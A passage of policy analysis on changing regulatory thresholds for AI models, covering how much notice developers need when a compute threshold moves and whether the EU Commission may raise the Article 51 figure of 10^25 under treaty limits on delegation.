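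How much notice people need depends on the direction of the change and its consequences. Raising a threshold frees developers from duties, so they need little warning, though the public may want to know why. Lowering one midway through a two-month training run could expose the developer to fines, even though the run was lawful when it began. To avoid this, the regulator could require a report immediately and delay penalties for a few months. Adding an animal to the UK Act binds only the government, so notice hardly matters.

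Another worry about delegation is that whoever moves a line may also change the law's purpose. The EU treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 qualifies if the aim is still to identify the most advanced models. Replacing "most advanced" with "most widely used" would not, even if both categories initially contained the same models. France and Germany want to help their own firms, which is a reason for a higher figure, but Article 51 provides for changes that make the threshold reflect the state of the art. To raise it, the Commission should have to show that 10^25 no longer does so and publish the evidence so that others can check it.
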